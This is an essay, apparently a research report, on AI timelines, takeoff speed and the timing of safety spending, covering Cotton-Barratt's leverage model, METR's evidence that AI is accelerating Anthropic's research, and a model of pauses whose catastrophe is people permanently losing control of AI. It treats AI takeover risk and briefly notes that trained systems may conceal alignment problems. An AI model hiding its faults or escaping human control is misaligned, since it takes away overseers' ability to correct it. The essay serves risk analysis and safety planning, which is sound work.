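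The result also depends a good deal on the assumption that success rises with the logarithm of total work, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If success rose with the square root instead, ten times as much work would reduce the value of an extra unit by a factor of only about 3.2. The first calculation would then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, and early scenarios would have no advantage.

The 2014 essay's argument depends to some extent on how hopeful people are about each kind of takeoff. If alignment definitely needed 1,000 researcher-years and a fast takeoff allowed only 100, a little more work on that scenario would achieve nothing. When a reader asked about this, the reply was that nobody has robust enough arguments about the difficulty of alignment to be so sure, and that any adjustment for hopefulness should be modest.

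### The same calculation with today's forecasts

Cotton-Barratt called the next 20 years "soon". That period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now expect very capable AI by then. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would fully automate programming by January 2035, if development went as fast as technically feasible. That would make the likelihood ratio at least 4. The ratio for human-level AI is probably lower, since automating programming is an easier milestone.

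Cotton-Barratt chose the cut-off to mark roughly where the best strategies diverge, and admitted that it was somewhat arbitrary. A funder today might set it much closer to the present. Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, and in March Kokotajlo gave a 28 per cent chance that expert-level AI would arrive before the end of the current presidential term.

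The table keeps the 2015 guesses for relevance and scarcity and changes the likelihood. A result above 1 favours work on early arrival. The last column shows the result if early AI has received three times as much past work as later AI, the reverse of the 2015 guess.

| Forecast of early arrival | Likelihood ratio | No effect on others' work | Work attracts more work, 2015 guess | Work attracts more work, guess reversed |
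|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2015, within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 | – |
| Ord, within five years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Kokotajlo in March, by January 2029 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Halstead, automated programming by January 2035 | 4 | 60 | 12 | 1.3 |

Ord's ratio for the next five years is almost the same as the 2015 researchers' ratio for the next twenty. If today's work has no effect on what others do, all four forecasts favour preparing for early arrival, but that result depends on a guess about how much more work a later arrival would attract. With Ord's forecast, a later arrival would have to attract at least 2.7 times as much work in total. The lowest guess in 2015 was 1.4, which would have reversed the result.

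If work attracts more work, the amount of past work on each problem matters more than the choice between Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's. Reversing the guess about past work divides every result by nine. The balance may well have reversed since 2015, because much current safety research concerns the models companies are building now. So someone deciding whether to recruit for a field should find out how large it already is before debating which forecast is right.

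If a funder thinks early and later arrival are equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the funder should prefer direct work on the early scenario unless that scenario will receive at least one and a half times as much work as the later one. The main objection to early-arrival work in 2015 was that early arrival was unlikely, which no longer applies at even odds.

### Short timelines and fast takeoffs

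The 2014 essay and the 2015 model address different uncertainties, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Suppose safety researchers do 1 unit of work a year until human-level AI arrives, and an alarmed society does 20 units a year during takeoff. A takeoff of a few weeks adds almost nothing. The total work before AI far surpasses people would then be:

| | Takeoff of a few weeks | Takeoff of ten years |
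|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI in 2 years | 2 | 202 |
| Human-level AI in 20 years | 20 | 220 |

With logarithmic returns and short timelines, an extra unit of work is worth about 100 times as much if takeoff is fast as if it is slow. The length of the timeline makes a tenfold difference if takeoff is fast, but hardly any if it is slow. A funder therefore can't conclude from short timelines alone that other help will be scarce.

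Many people expect short timelines and fast takeoff to go together. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives two reasons. First, AI could speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to manufacture more of them. Software can improve fastest and will probably be the first of these that AI automates, so an early takeoff would probably be driven by software, while a later one might depend more on factories. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult, slow or expensive, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to move beyond it.

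*What the hell happened with AI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a similar connection. If a shortage of computing power holds back AI research, a company could replace all its researchers with AI and only double its rate of progress. Computing power may also become harder to increase after about 2030, when AI companies will already be using a huge fraction of the world's chips and can't keep diverting them from phones and games. If AI has not automated its own research by then, both the wait for that automation and the takeoff could be longer.

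A gradual takeoff can also shorten timelines. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a 2022 online essay, points out that in this scenario AI becomes useful well before it reaches human level and speeds up the remaining research. Suppose human-level AI needs 100 units of research and people do 5 a year. If AI doesn't help along the way, the work takes 20 years. If AI doubles the rate of research after ten years, the work takes 15. But if human-level AI needs 200 units, the work takes 25 years even with that help.

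At a given level of difficulty, a gradual takeoff tends to come sooner, but greater difficulty makes takeoff both more gradual and later. Commenters on the essay objected that the first effect also depends on what else is held constant, and that it disappears if AI research is already receiving all the investment it can use. Someone who learns that takeoff will be slow therefore cannot conclude much about when it will happen without knowing why it will be slow.

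A fast takeoff on a short timeline is no longer a remote possibility. Wiblin quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that a relatively fast takeoff could start very soon and that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". Wiblin agrees, but also thinks takeoff could be much slower and last into the mid-2030s.

### How much success would be worth

In Cotton-Barratt's model, preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor dispute this. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They measure a person's leverage on the risk of AI taking over as the reduction in risk that person can achieve, multiplied by how good the future would be if AI did not take over.

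To estimate how good it would be, they assume that most of the expected value lies in nearly ideal futures, then estimate the chance of passing four hurdles to reach one. Each probability in the table assumes that the world has avoided an AI takeover and passed the hurdles listed above it.

| Hurdle | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not gain control of nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
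| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

To estimate the top hurdle for 2027, for example, Taylor guessed that China had a 10 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival, and that this would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. Taylor gave the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage, with a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it did. The combined risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. For 2035, Taylor raised China's chance to 30 per cent but cut the American coup risk to 10 per cent,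 because a slower takeoff would give institutions more time to respond.

The 2035 product is 1.29 times the 2027 one for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill, so they put the value of the future about 30 to 50 per cent higher on the medium timeline. Both expected a worse future if AI arrived in 2045, mainly because they thought authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. Taylor's product for that date was 0.14 and MacAskill's was 0.043.

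MacAskill and Taylor describe several of these numbers as "illegible guesses". They had expected the longest timeline to come out best, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured the shortest. Their estimates of the future's absolute value differ by a factor of four or five, although their ratios are similar. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two hurdles about values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. If only the top two hurdles are counted, the future is 4 to 6 per cent better on the medium timeline. A government whose aim was to avoid tyranny and mass death would have little reason to use the larger figure.

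Their estimate is still useful for choosing which timeline to work on. If the future is worth 50 per cent more on a medium timeline, and the two timelines are equally likely, a person who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the medium timeline should prefer to work on the short one only if they could reduce risk there by more than 1.5 points. Differences in likelihood can easily matter more than this difference in value. A person who thought the short timeline twice as likely as the medium one would need a reduction of only 0.75 points.

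Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly pass this test, because others would not have time to learn the work. Funders probably do not pass it, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in two years, which is too short for new organisations to grow or new researchers to train. On a longer timeline, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of controllable AI systems to do research. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035.

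They also give growth as a reason for funders to favour longer timelines. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But in Cotton-Barratt's model, growth gives a funder no advantage if everyone else's spending grows just as fast, because each dollar then achieves correspondingly less. The stronger reason to favour longer timelines is the shortage of good things to fund on short ones.

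The advice changes for people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason better. Their work matters only if AI does not take over, and MacAskill and Taylor think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines. They therefore tentatively recommend that these people focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives in ten or more years.

### Hedging and betting

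Ord supports hedging towards an early arrival of AI, which means giving that scenario somewhat more of the total effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments still do far too little of this. AI safety specialists already do a lot, and he fears that some have moved from hedging to betting, with plans that work only if AI comes soon.

Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns suggest where the line falls. Suppose a community has a budget A to divide between work that helps only if AI comes early and work that helps only if it comes later. Early arrival has probability p. If AI comes later, other people will add an amount R to the later work. The best share of the budget to spend on early arrival is

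p × (1 + R/A),

up to a maximum of the whole budget. If p is 0.2 and nobody else will ever contribute, the share is 20 per cent. If later contributions will match today's budget, it is 40 per cent. If they will be four times as large or more, the community should spend everything on early arrival, even though AI will probably come later.

A bet that looks reckless for one community could therefore be a sensible hedge for the world. But the formula assumes that later money can buy everything today's money can, which is untrue of work with a long lead time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the July interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that work on short timelines is more neglected and more concrete. But he argues that although a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, this matters little if the project would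 otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative. Few projects have an advantage that large, and Ord's guess in *Broad Timelines* is more moderate. He thinks that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI arriving early.

One reader of that essay replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. They gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. They thought that work aimed at short timelines stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. Forethought partly agrees, since researchers who prepare for an early arrival can move to other problems if it doesn't happen. But recruiting students or building a safety field in China takes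 years, and starting later would lose some of the benefit.

Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that too few people would prepare for scenarios where AI comes early. If AI does not come soon, someone who spent twenty years preparing for its early arrival will probably look foolish, even if the decision was right given what they knew. Ord now sees people avoiding long projects for much the same reason. They imagine how they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. He thinks that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, but that each person need not prepare for all of them. Similarly, a town beside a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts this year, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away.

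Ord isn't sure that specialists have gone too far, because nobody knows what all of them are working on. A survey of how many people are preparing for each period would help settle the question. It would also replace the guess about past work that the growth version of Cotton-Barratt's model depends on.

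## Why a slow takeoff may not stay predictable

The advice to aim early research at fast takeoffs assumes that a slow takeoff will leave time to prepare later. A government might go further and postpone most of its safety work until takeoff begins, expecting to have ten years to hire people, pass laws and watch AI improve. But AI could change the world so much in those ten years that the government's plans would be out of date. Progress that began slowly could also speed up, leaving the government three years instead of ten.

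### A world that AI has already changed

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the best-known account of slow takeoff, argues that somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone can build AGI itself. That version would already transform the economy and give its owners great military power. Christiano therefore thought the main disagreement about takeoff was over what happens before superintelligence, and expected very powerful AI to exist for years before incredibly powerful AI.

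*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than twenty years. Doubling in four requires about 19 per cent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. So a slow takeoff by this definition can still overturn whole industries within one or two parliamentary terms. Christiano also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

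A slow takeoff would change the role of today's safety researchers. The online essay *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that many alignment problems will then first appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, so people who have never worried about catastrophe will have reasons to work on them. One reader replied that companies will tend to train their systems to conceal those problems, in which case the danger may be no more obvious than before.

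A 2020 essay on the EA Forum argued that if AI changes society a great deal before it becomes dangerous, a policy or institution designed now may be irrelevant when people need it. Mass unemployment, for instance, could come well before superhuman AI and lead to unrest. The ministers who founded a safety agency might then lose office to successors who cared only about jobs.

People might also stop listening to warnings. They could come to expect strict safety measures for AI, as they do for nuclear power, but according to the essay, it is more plausible that years of living with AI would make concern look alarmist. This reaction would be somewhat reasonable, since each uneventful year is some evidence of safety, though weak evidence about much more capable systems.

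Dependence also makes stopping harder. In the examples recalled for the essay, societies that gave up a technology mostly did so because its harm was visible and continuing, or because they lost little by stopping. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on AI would lose a lot by stopping. People also check a tool less as they come to trust it. They rarely check a calculator's sums by hand, so one that was occasionally and subtly wrong could mislead its owner for years.

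A slow takeoff may also lack an obvious moment to stop and check. The first nuclear test provided one, and physicists calculated beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. With gradual progress, each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. If ten successive models each carry a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 per cent, yet no single release may seem worth halting.

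The essay still presents a slow takeoff as safer overall. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a fault, and outsiders have more time to notice and restrain a reckless project. But outsiders can do this only through competent institutions, and a government that waits for takeoff before building them would have to do so during the upheaval.

### Arrival in 2028 and in 2035

Ord's comparison of two arrival dates for transformative AI suggests how much can change in a few years. A later arrival is different from a slower takeoff, but in both cases a plan has to keep working through the intervening years. If transformative AI comes in 2028, Ord expects much the same companies and technologies as today, and probably the same American president. He would bet on something like the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company recklessly sets AI to improving itself.

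By 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. The past nine years brought a pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the growing isolation of the United States, and Ord sees no reason to expect the next nine to be quieter. People who warned about AI may also have lost influence by then because the transformation they described had not yet happened.

Ord therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about plans that depend on the details of today's world, and more open to plans that could not work yet. He also thinks safety advocates should compromise less to please the current leaders of companies and governments. During a long takeoff, AI would cause changes on top of these ordinary ones, so a plan written at the start could go out of date faster than Ord's comparison suggests.

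### Progress that speeds up

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Several companies had trained much larger models without a very large jump in ability. METR now says that a marked acceleration at Anthropic began about two months later.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main public measure was an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October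 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Either the index scored Anthropic's older models too low, or Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The tests also consist of well-specified tasks, and the newest models are approaching the maximum score on many of them. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot see the redacted evidence, so they have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust.

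Few outsiders predicted the acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. A government that relied on public models to detect a faster takeoff would have had little sign of it for most of a year.

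METR's other November finding does come from public models, and concerns their "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this by how long a human expert would take to do a task, so a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour. When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the measure, the leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

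Going from a 40-hour week to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes between five and six doublings. Those would take a little over three years at the old rate and less than two at the new one. A government that had planned a three-year programme around the old trend would now expect to finish it more than a year too late.

That calculation treats every doubling as equally difficult, which is doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also has few measured human times for the longest tasks. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight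 hours or more and estimated the rest. The human times in the new version are mostly estimates too.

### How faster research could feed on itself

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic investigation, thinks a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She points out that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute 50 points of progress a year. If the total doubles to 200 while computing power still contributes 50, better methods must contribute 150, three times as much as before.

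Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, research output is proportional to

√(L × C),

where L is labour and C is computing power for experiments. Tripling the output with the same C requires nine times as much labour. Because the easiest ideas go first, keeping up the faster pace requires more still. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. If better models go on to speed up the search for still better ones, Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

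Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that progress will keep accelerating. For that to happen, a more capable model must provide more research labour, the labour must add to total research effort, and the effort must produce a more capable model. Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first link and weaker evidence for the other two. Research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power, so a shortage of chips clearly does not make extra labour useless. Chips could still become a bottleneck later, especially if some improvements can be found only by training larger models. Even then, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times as fast.

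A slow takeoff could become a fast one if each advance takes less time than the one before. Suppose five equal advances separate human-level AI from AI far beyond human ability, and the first takes a year. If the rest also take a year each, takeoff lasts five years. If each takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, they take 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 months, and takeoff lasts less than three years.

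After the second advance, progress would be less than four months ahead of the steady schedule, which a minister could easily put down to luck. Yet the remaining three advances would take 13 months instead of 36. A two-year programme to hire and train inspectors, started then, would finish 11 months after takeoff ended. If a shortage of computing power stopped the acceleration after the second advance, the other three would take 8.4 months each, and the programme would finish a month before takeoff ended.

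The lost time would matter less if AI sped up safety research by the same amount. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which would have given some indication of whether this was happening. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the investigation before METR reached a conclusion.

### Whether organisations will set the pace

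Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect its effects to be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly, because people and organisations take time to change. A hospital can buy access to a better model in an afternoon, for example, but may need years to settle who is responsible when the model misses a tumour. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

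They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and METR's latest tests partly support this. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year ago every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to tell how quickly the gap is closing.

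AI also does worse on the work AI companies give it than METR's chart suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to work out the length of task their models could complete 80 per cent of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, and the gap has been widening.

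This is good evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of how soon AI will do people's jobs. It is weaker evidence about the speed of AI research, since a researcher can give AI hundreds of short tasks and check the results. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but still estimated that progress had doubled.

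AI companies also face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than hospitals do. They write their own software, their staff are keen to use it, and they don't need a customer's permission to automate an experiment. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while most workplaces changed slowly. Slow adoption would leave society less dependent on AI and better able to restrain it. But it would also give voters less reason to worry, so the surge of public concern that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected from a slow takeoff might not come before the most dangerous systems were built.

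If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a government has longer to adapt to AI's economic effects but may not have longer to prepare for the most capable systems. They urge institutional reform rather than waiting, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Both take years to build, and a government would want them whether takeoff was fast or slow.

### Which early plans survive

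American export controls on advanced chips are an example of a plan that may work less well if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. If it arrives in 2028, the controls could leave China short of computing power when it matters most. If it arrives in 2035, Ord thinks they may have backfired, because Chinese companies will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build their own chip industry. The White House considered this risk while drafting the controls but, according to Ord, focused on shorter timelines. The controls may still have been a reasonable bet on an early arrival, but lifting them later would not remove any chip factories China had built in response.

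The leading AI companies and the policy questions have changed since Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, but people who had learned to think about regulating AI could turn to the new questions. If AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, a government could consult them the same week, whereas founding the field at that point would take years. A specialist in one law or one type of model would be less adaptable, and expertise is of little use to a government that refuses to listen.

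A detailed plan can still be worth making if it does enough good in the circumstances it fits. Suppose it does twice as much good as general-purpose capacity if AI develops as expected, and none otherwise. It is then the better choice only if AI is more likely than not to develop as expected. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, no presidential term had more than a 35 per cent chance of being when expert-level AI arrived. A plan that fitted only the most likely term would have had to do almost three times as much good as general-purpose capacity to be worth choosing over it.

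The November forecasts put more weight on the next two years, which strengthens the case for detailed plans for the systems that companies are building now, but not for a detailed plan for 2032. Foundational research can stay useful for longer, because a reliable way to check the work of an AI more capable than its checkers would help whether takeoff lasts two years or ten. But if progress speeds up, research that needs a decade will be too late unless it produces something useful along the way.

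Deferring effort is riskiest when it depends on a calm period that may never come. A funder who saves money for a slow takeoff may find too few trained people to hire if takeoff speeds up, even though money is among the most flexible resources. For this reason, Winter and Bullock want governments to build that capacity now. A funder who prefers to save could at least decide in advance what would trigger spending, such as a 50 per cent rise in the rate of progress at any leading company. To notice the rise in time, the funder would need figures from the companies' unreleased models.

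## Calculated schedules for money, pauses and safety compute

A funder who saves money for a later stage of AI development still has to decide how much to spend in the meantime. Several researchers have tried to calculate the best schedule, some for a charitable fund over decades and others for an AI company in its last months before superintelligence. Their answers differ widely, and much of the difference comes from inputs that nobody has measured.

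### How quickly to spend a fund

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagined one funder controlling all the money that the effective altruism community had set aside for AI risk. The funder divides its yearly spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means some control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or government policy.

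In the simplest version, all the spending goes on research. The fund M earns interest at a rate r, the funder spends x a year, and the yearly changes in the fund and in the stock of research are

rM − x and x^0.3.

The exponent 0.3 means that returns diminish, so if the funder doubles its spending in one year, it gets only 23 per cent more research that year. Spending 50 in each of two years therefore produces about 62 per cent more research than spending 100 in one. Interest also adds little, since a yearly budget that has grown by 20 per cent buys only 5.6 per cent more research.

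The full version adds several reasons to hurry or to wait. Research loses about 3 per cent of its value each year. Influence loses half its value in under three years, and its price rises as other groups compete for it, eventually reaching 50 times its 2015 level. The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate, so spending on a hard problem achieves little until the funder reaches the steep part of the curve.

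The funder wants AGI to go well whenever it arrives. If Q(t) is the chance of success should AGI arrive at time t, and p(t) is the probability of its arriving then, the funder maximises

∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt.

Cook and Corlouer set d at 2 per cent a year to allow for other disasters that would make the work useless. They assumed that the fund's growth would slow from 20 per cent a year to 8.5 per cent, roughly the historical return on American shares.

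The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year until 2030. The percentages in the headings are the chances of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Median date for AGI | Easy problem (25%) | Medium (10%) | Hard (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Every figure is above 3 per cent a year, the most that Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending. With a median of 2030, a harder problem calls for faster spending, because the funder has no time to build up its money. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it calls for slower spending, because the funder can first save enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

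The benefit of a better schedule also varies widely. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median of 2030, the best schedule beat steady spending of 4 per cent a year by 39 per cent. For a hard problem and a median of 2050, the advantage was less than 2 per cent.

The calculation has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose their values, spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". A month after publication, Cook tried ranges of values instead of single guesses and found that the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 per cent before and 6 per cent after. That result came from a small number of simulations, but it is a better guide for an uncertain funder than the 35 per cent, which applies to only one combination of timeline and difficulty.

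### Why Dickens's rates are lower

Michael Dickens reached lower rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his calculation, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest in the market. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If the funder hasn't paid for enough research by the time it arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, everyone survives and the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things.

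If the median date for AGI is 2050, the funder's spending should peak at about 3 per cent a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5 per cent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that. If it is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for the first 50 years.

The rates are lower mainly because Dickens values money left over after AGI at the logarithm of the amount. Suppose a funder has 100 units and could spend half of them to raise the chance of survival from p to q. Spending would change the expected value from p × ln 100, or 4.6p, to q × ln 50, or 3.9q, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by about 18 per cent or more, for example from 50 to 59 per cent. Cook and Corlouer's funder, who has no use for leftover money, would accept a much smaller improvement. An earlier draft of Dickens's essay also gave leftover money no value,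 and its funder spent far more each decade, sometimes everything at once.

Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so the funder loses nothing by leaving most of the work to one late burst. Cook and Corlouer assume diminishing returns, which make such a burst wasteful. This difference probably widens the gap between their answers, though neither essay tests it.

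Which treatment is better depends on whether the funder has uses for its money besides AI safety, as a foundation that also pays for malaria nets does. It is also unclear whether money will still matter after AGI. Dickens suggests that savings might give a friendly AGI a useful start, or AGI might change the economy so much that they become irrelevant.

Both calculations favour building capacity when AGI is far away. Dickens modelled labour instead of money in a case where recruiting increases the workforce by 20 per cent a year and the median AGI date is 2050. The best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050, then put about 30 per cent of each decade's labour into research. Cook and Corlouer's alternative version separates things that grow, such as people, skills and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date. In that version, the community should put at most about 3 per cent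 of its capacity a year into direct work if the median is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 per cent if it is 2030. These results agree with Ord's 2014 advice. As timelines shorten, the case for building capacity weakens for the same reason his advice does.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer published their results on 24 October 2022. They counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, and assumed that at least $4 billion of the total would go to AI risk. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later.

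Without that fortune, the community's growth since 2015 falls from about 21 to about 7 per cent a year. Slower growth and a smaller fund both lower the best rate of spending in Cook and Corlouer's calculation, but even with 5 per cent growth the best rate was higher than the community's actual rate. Losing money mattered more than changing the schedule. Halving the starting fund reduced the discounted chance of success from 32 to 22 per cent.

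Forecasts have moved in the other direction. In October 2022, the median on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2040 for a form of AGI. Kokotajlo's median in March 2026 was 2030 for expert-level AI, and the November forecasts predict even earlier dates. A funder who accepts these newer forecasts has less time than the eight years, from 2022 to 2030, in the top row of the table.

Money spent late may also have become more valuable. Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is close. They expected that doubling spending in that period would buy only 3.5 per cent more research, because a few people inside a laboratory would be doing all the useful work. But AI agents can now do some safety research quickly and cheaply, as they did in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. If a safety fund can buy a lot of this labour in the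 last months before AGI, it should reserve more money for those months than it would have in 2022.

These changes don't cancel out neatly, so someone would have to rerun the calculation to find the rate it now supports. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 probably needs to worry less about the exact rate than about finding good projects. Cook and Corlouer already thought funders were short of promising grants and people to assess them, and Forethought sees the same problem on short timelines.

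### What a month's pause is worth

A company faces a similar choice once its AI starts to speed up AI research, but it has months instead of decades. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to Pace the US Frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American companies at that stage. Dario Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

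The AI Futures Project described four options, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises:

- A company temporarily stops improving its most capable models and uses all its computing power to serve customers.
- A company reserves minimum shares of its computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research.
- A company does its AI research with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier.
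- Outside assessors hold each company below a maximum risk, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare such rules. In the model, takeoff is the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI.

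Gan distinguishes two kinds of risk, following Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk grows with the time spent at a given level of capability, because a dangerous model that runs for longer has more chances to do harm. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, because developers do not yet know how the new model will behave. If a company pauses, it stops adding step risk, but the state risk from its existing model continues.

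Hazard is the chance per month of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386. Suppose the company stops developing stronger models for a month and continues its safety research. The month's research reduces all later hazard by a fraction m. If A is the hazard still ahead, the research removes about mA. But the existing model remains dangerous during the month, which adds a hazard of w. The value of the month is therefore

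v = mA − w.

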